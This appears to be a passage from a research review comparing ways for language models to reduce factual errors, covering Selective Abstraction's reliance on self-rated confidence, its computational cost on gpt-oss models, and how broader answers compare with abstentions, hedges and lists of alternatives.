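Selective Abstraction depends on the model's own ratings instead, and these are only moderately reliable. For gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.74, and a score based on token probabilities reached 0.69. The probability of "True" when the model judged its own claim reached only 0.35, which is worse than chance. The choice of score changes which claims the method makes broader, but making claims broader still did better than deleting them when Goren and colleagues used token probabilities.

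Selective Abstraction requires considerably more computation. On ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took 109 seconds on average to reply with little reasoning and 281 seconds with Selective Abstraction. For gpt-oss-20b, the time rose from 8.5 to 80 seconds. Longer reasoning took a similar amount of time but reduced errors less. With gpt-oss-120b, it lowered the risk from 81% to 79%, while Selective Abstraction lowered it to 64% and kept 76% of the information. Training moves most of the computation to an earlier stage, but it has to be repeated for each new model.

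### Broader answers, abstentions and hedges

A broader answer can convey partial knowledge that would be lost if the model abstained. Goren and colleagues' comparison of broadening claims with deleting them supports this for longer texts, since deleting a claim amounts to abstaining on it. But Gemma's results on new kinds of question show the risk of training that makes a model less likely to abstain.

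None of these experiments tests hedges fairly against broader answers. Ellinger and Groh's scoring treats "possibly York" as a plain answer of York, so a hedge gets no credit for warning the reader. An answer can also combine a broader claim with a hedge, as in "April 1991, possibly the 20th". This separates what the model's samples support from what they don't, and gives the reader a date to check. Ellinger and Groh suggest this combination but have not tried it.

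Sometimes naming the alternatives is more informative than giving a broader answer. Suppose half of a model's samples give 1929 and half give 1930. The years fall in different decades, so the most specific value they share in Ellinger and Groh's training is the twentieth century. "1929 or 1930" would narrow the date to two years, but Ellinger and Groh's scoring cannot evaluate answers that list alternatives.
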